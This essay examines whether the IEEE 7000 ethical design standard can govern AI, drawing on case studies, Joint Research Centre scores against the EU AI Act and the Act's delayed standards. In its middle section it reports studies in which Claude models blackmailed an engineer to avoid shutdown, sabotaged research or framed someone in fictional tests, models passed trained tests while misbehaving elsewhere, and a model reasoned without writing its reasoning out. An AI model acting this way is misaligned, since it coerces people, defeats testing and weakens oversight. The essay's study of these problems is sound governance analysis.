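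They then spread the 14 groups out on a table and discussed them with the chief executive. They recommended putting knowledge first, which would have made the platform a place where doctors helped one another with difficult cases. He chose equality, so that any patient could reach a good specialist regardless of income or insurance. The choice affected the whole design, because a platform for doctors would have stored and shared a lot of patient data and needed strong security, while the chief executive's version needed to keep very little of it.

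Participants had warned that asking doctors to rate their colleagues could lead to distrust and competition. The chief executive heard this a year into the project and did not want to accept it. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, he spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, then abandoned the rating idea when they refused to cooperate. The case suggests that the analysis can reveal a serious problem that a business plan does not address. But it is a single case, reported by the people who carried out the analysis, and they do not say why the associations refused.

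Timing also matters, because once a company has decided what to sell, its managers are less willing to hear that the idea itself is the problem. Spiekermann and Winkler say that a company can apply the method to an existing product but must be prepared to invest heavily, because the results often require a different technical architecture. A small company may also depend on outside suppliers that will not let it inspect their systems. It then has to find another supplier, build the component itself or accept the risk.

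### Reports from organisations

The chief technology officer of Yoma, a platform run by UNICEF, tried the method and told Spiekermann that it would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system". He said he would "definitely use it again" because it focused on what stakeholders valued instead of what a founder wanted. His figure is one person's estimate, given to one of the method's developers, and it is unclear what the percentage refers to. It also describes a change in the design process, which could be large without improving the product for its users.

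More recent reports come from business. *How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements* (Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann, 2025), published in the magazine *IEEE Software*, draws on interviews about how the standard came about and how companies first adopted it. It appeared in a column co-edited by Olaf Zimmermann, who describes the column in *Reports of Insights, Stories and Experience Reports* as a place to share what did and did not work in real projects. Such accounts can show other companies what to expect, but they are not controlled tests.

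The Austrian consultancy msg Plaut has used the standard on new business software with an AI assistant for the country's largest private education provider. In an interview for IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder, who leads the consultancy's requirements work, said that workshops had helped the team find risks early and question the business model behind a project. She said the workshops had also built trust with the works council, which represents employees, and that the client valued the chance to raise worries openly. Schröder did not give any measurements or an example of a requirement that changed as a result, and her team was still developing the system.

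## Can a design process govern AI? The argument step by step

People who promote design standards for AI may be making either of two claims. The modest claim is that a good design process is a useful safeguard alongside law, testing and outside oversight. The strong claim is that AI would need little other governance if every developer followed a good design process.

Hardly anyone defends the strong claim outright, though IEEE comes closest in its advertising. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* page calls its certification "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI", which suggests that an assessor can settle whether a system is ethical. The modest claim has wider support. *Ethically Aligned Design* calls for regulators as well as good design, and even critics such as Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, accept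 that standards can spread good practice.

The strong claim is still worth testing, because the places where it fails are the ones that other kinds of governance have to cover. It needs four premises:

1. The team knows at design time how people will use the system.
2. What the team writes down as a requirement ends up in the system's behaviour.
3. Conformity shows that a system is ethical, and companies will seek it.
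4. Governing each system well amounts to governing AI.

As an example, suppose a company wants software that ranks job applicants, and builds it on a general-purpose model from an AI developer.

### Knowing the context of use

A team using IEEE 7000 begins by describing the system and its setting. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, examined how well this suits AI. They reviewed eight IEEE documents to see how far each could support the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, with two experts assessing each document separately before agreeing on a joint verdict. They found that IEEE 7000 works best for systems with a well-defined context, rather than generic products such as general-purpose AI. They did not count this against the standard, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems also depend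 on a system's intended purpose.

A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its uses can change faster than its developer's precautions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour consisted of conversations with a user. This had worked for chatbots but was not enough for agents, which use software tools to act on their own. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

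Defenders can reply that companies should apply the process to each product built on a model. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend something similar for technologies with too many uses to describe. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* also expects the Act's standards to cover high-risk products that contain a general-purpose model. The reply works well for the hiring tool because the company knows which jobs it is filling and can interview recruiters (direct stakeholders) and applicants (indirect stakeholders).

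But the company cannot retrain a model that belongs to someone else, so through its analysis it may identify changes that only the developer can make. Many people also use a general-purpose assistant directly, with no company in between to define a context. In those cases, the developer can analyse broad kinds of use, such as medical advice or programming, but not the particular settings that IEEE 7000 was written for.

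### From a written requirement to a model's behaviour

One of the company's ethical value requirements might be that the tool does not mark down older applicants. In ordinary software, an engineer could leave age out of the scoring rule. A trained model has no such rule to edit, so its developer has to rely on its training to carry over to situations the training did not cover.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how well such training carries over, using three fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unethically 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to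 about 1%.

They reached the same level with one twenty-eighth of the data by training the model on quite different material, in which an AI gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that a written specification can matter a great deal. They gave two models identical training in good behaviour, but first trained each on documents about a different specification, and the models adopted different values.

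These results partly support the second premise, since what developers write can shape how a model behaves, especially if they include the reasons. But Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Testable requirements carry the same risk, because a developer can train a model to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem, which then becomes harder to detect.

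More recent experience at Anthropic is no more reassuring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic is reporting on its own models, but it has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

Many controls lie outside the model. The hiring company can use ordinary code to remove birth dates and graduation years before the model sees an application, and it can have a recruiter read every application that the tool ranks low. It can also test the requirement by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. Soler Garrido and colleagues consider it a strength of IEEE 7000 that teams can test ethical requirements alongside technical ones.

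This reply works well for a tool that only ranks applications, but less well for an agent that can search the web, write to applicants and arrange interviews, because testers cannot try everything it might do. Monitoring may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read what it writes may miss more of what it is doing. The second premise therefore holds for requirements that code or people can enforce, but much less reliably for those that depend on the model's own conduct.

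### What conformity proves

The Joint Research Centre's experts also scored how well each IEEE document covered the requirements of the draft AI Act. The table shows their scores for IEEE 7000 and for drafts of two related standards. A dash means they gave no score.

| Requirement in the draft Act | IEEE 7000 (ethical design) | IEEE 7001 draft (transparency) | IEEE 7003 draft (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
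| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 |
| Transparency to users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Record keeping | – | 0.75 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 |

The score roughly combines how much of an article of the Act a standard covers with how deeply it covers it. A score of 1 would mean that the standard covered the whole article in ideal detail, and any score above 0 means that some of it would help. The score does not mean that a company following IEEE 7000 has a 56% chance of managing its risks properly. It also doesn't measure a standard's quality. The draft standard on transparency scored lower on transparency than IEEE 7000 did because the Act requires specific items in a system's instructions, while the draft is mostly about explaining how a system behaves. The experts agreed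 on the scores through discussion and advised readers not to rely on the numbers alone.

IEEE 7000 lost marks on risk management mainly because it concentrates on the early stages of a project, while the Act requires companies to keep managing risks after launch. The experts also wanted more detail on problems specific to AI, such as flawed training data.

They thought an auditor could easily check conformity to IEEE 7000 because the standard specifies the evidence in detail. But they warned that conformity does not guarantee that the values a company has chosen match the risks the Act addresses. The standard requires companies to give priority to legal requirements but otherwise allows many different sets of values. The hiring company could put speed and convenience first, document every step and conform. The experts recommended building European values into the standard and giving them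 priority in conformity checks. That would bring the standard closer to the law but also reintroduce the kind of ready-made list that IEEE's working group had wanted teams to avoid.

Gornet and Maxwell go further and argue that no technical standard can certify respect for fundamental rights. A product safety standard can set a threshold, such as how long a door must resist fire, but a threshold for fairness would amount to an official level of acceptable discrimination. Their example is COMPAS, software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Critics found that it penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness, while its maker showed that it was fair by another. Many such measures cannot be satisfied at the same time, so choosing between them is a moral and legal decision, which Gornet and Maxwell want regulators and judges to make case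 by case.

They also fear "ethics washing", in which a company publishes only the measure on which its product does well. Buyers may then trust a label too much. For example, the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to declare compliance with EU law, has appeared on seriously defective breast implants and glucose monitors.

This criticism does not apply to much of what IEEE 7000 does. Gornet and Maxwell accept that standards can define measures, give companies a common vocabulary and describe how to carry out an impact assessment. IEEE 7000 leaves the choice of fairness measure to the project team, so it does not set an official level of acceptable discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell object to treating the resulting certificate as proof that the team chose well.

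Certification can add some of what a process standard lacks. IEEE CertifAIEd, a separate scheme covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, has criteria for outcomes as well as procedures. Soler Garrido and colleagues, who described an early version, say that the criteria applied to a product depend on an analysis of its harms and benefits, and that assessors can recommend improvements as well as pass or fail it. They found the criteria broad but less detailed than the standards, and wanted some of the evidence to be more concrete and objective. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result does not have to apply.

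### Where the AI Act stands in late 2026

Law can provide a stronger incentive. Once the EU lists a European standard in its *Official Journal* as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply. Companies may comply in other ways, but they have to prove it themselves. Gornet and Maxwell consider this so commercially risky that harmonised standards are nearly compulsory in practice. These standards can also reduce outside scrutiny, because providers of some high-risk systems may check their own products, instead of using an independent assessor, if they follow them.

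Most of these standards do not exist yet. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, they announced emergency measures to finish key standards by the end of 2026, including a small group to complete six of the most delayed drafts (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the delay was one reason why the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028.

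The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced its listing on 19 October 2026. An earlier draft had failed to win enough votes and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The other standards were still in development in October, and the Commission has to review each one before listing it. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers their developers to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of compliance.

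IEEE 7000 does not seem to have a formal role in this system. It is not a harmonised standard, and CEN and CENELEC are drafting their own standard for risk management, the area where IEEE 7000 scored best. Their draft covers risks to fundamental rights and includes methods for judging whether a company has reduced risk to an acceptable level. If the final version also sets that level, it will conflict with Gornet and Maxwell's view that a standard should never do so.

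IEEE 7000 could still gain a larger role. In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider use of outside technical specifications and contributions from other standards organisations (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

Gornet and Maxwell also question the legitimacy of harmonised standards, since industry experts dominate the committees that write them and the people whom AI affects have little say. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness about how the standards for the Act are developed.

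### Beyond a single system

Even if the hiring tool met every requirement, some problems would be beyond the project's scope. Other employers may buy tools built on the same model. If the model underrates an applicant because of an unusual career, all of them may turn her down, even though each employer worked carefully and found few errors in its own tool. No team would see this pattern in its own data.

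A company that spends months consulting stakeholders may lose customers to a competitor that does not, and its own conformity does not oblige competitors to conform. Its design team also cannot prevent all misuse. A manager might use the tool to screen out people who seem likely to join a union, and someone else could use the underlying model for a harmful purpose without following any design process.

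Another question is whether to build a system at all. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, studied prominent public statements on ethical AI and found that they mostly limited ethical debate to how experts should design and use these systems, with little attention to whether anyone should build them. Any method that begins once a project exists can also neglect this question, although the problem is smaller for IEEE 7000 as Spiekermann and Winkler present it, since they ask executives to consider not building the system. But if an executive decides against a product, other companies can still sell it.

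Under its human rights principle, *Ethically Aligned Design* calls for standards and regulatory bodies to oversee the use of autonomous and intelligent systems, rather than leaving these matters to designers. Its chapter on policy asks governments to develop the expertise to regulate these systems. The AI Act already does some of this. It bans certain practices, which takes the decision away from individual companies, and places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. It also provides for a database of high-risk systems, which might help regulators notice when many employers depend on the same model.

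This reply is convincing, but it requires dropping the fourth premise, because it relies on governments to do what design teams cannot. Design records such as the Value Register could still help regulators investigate complaints.
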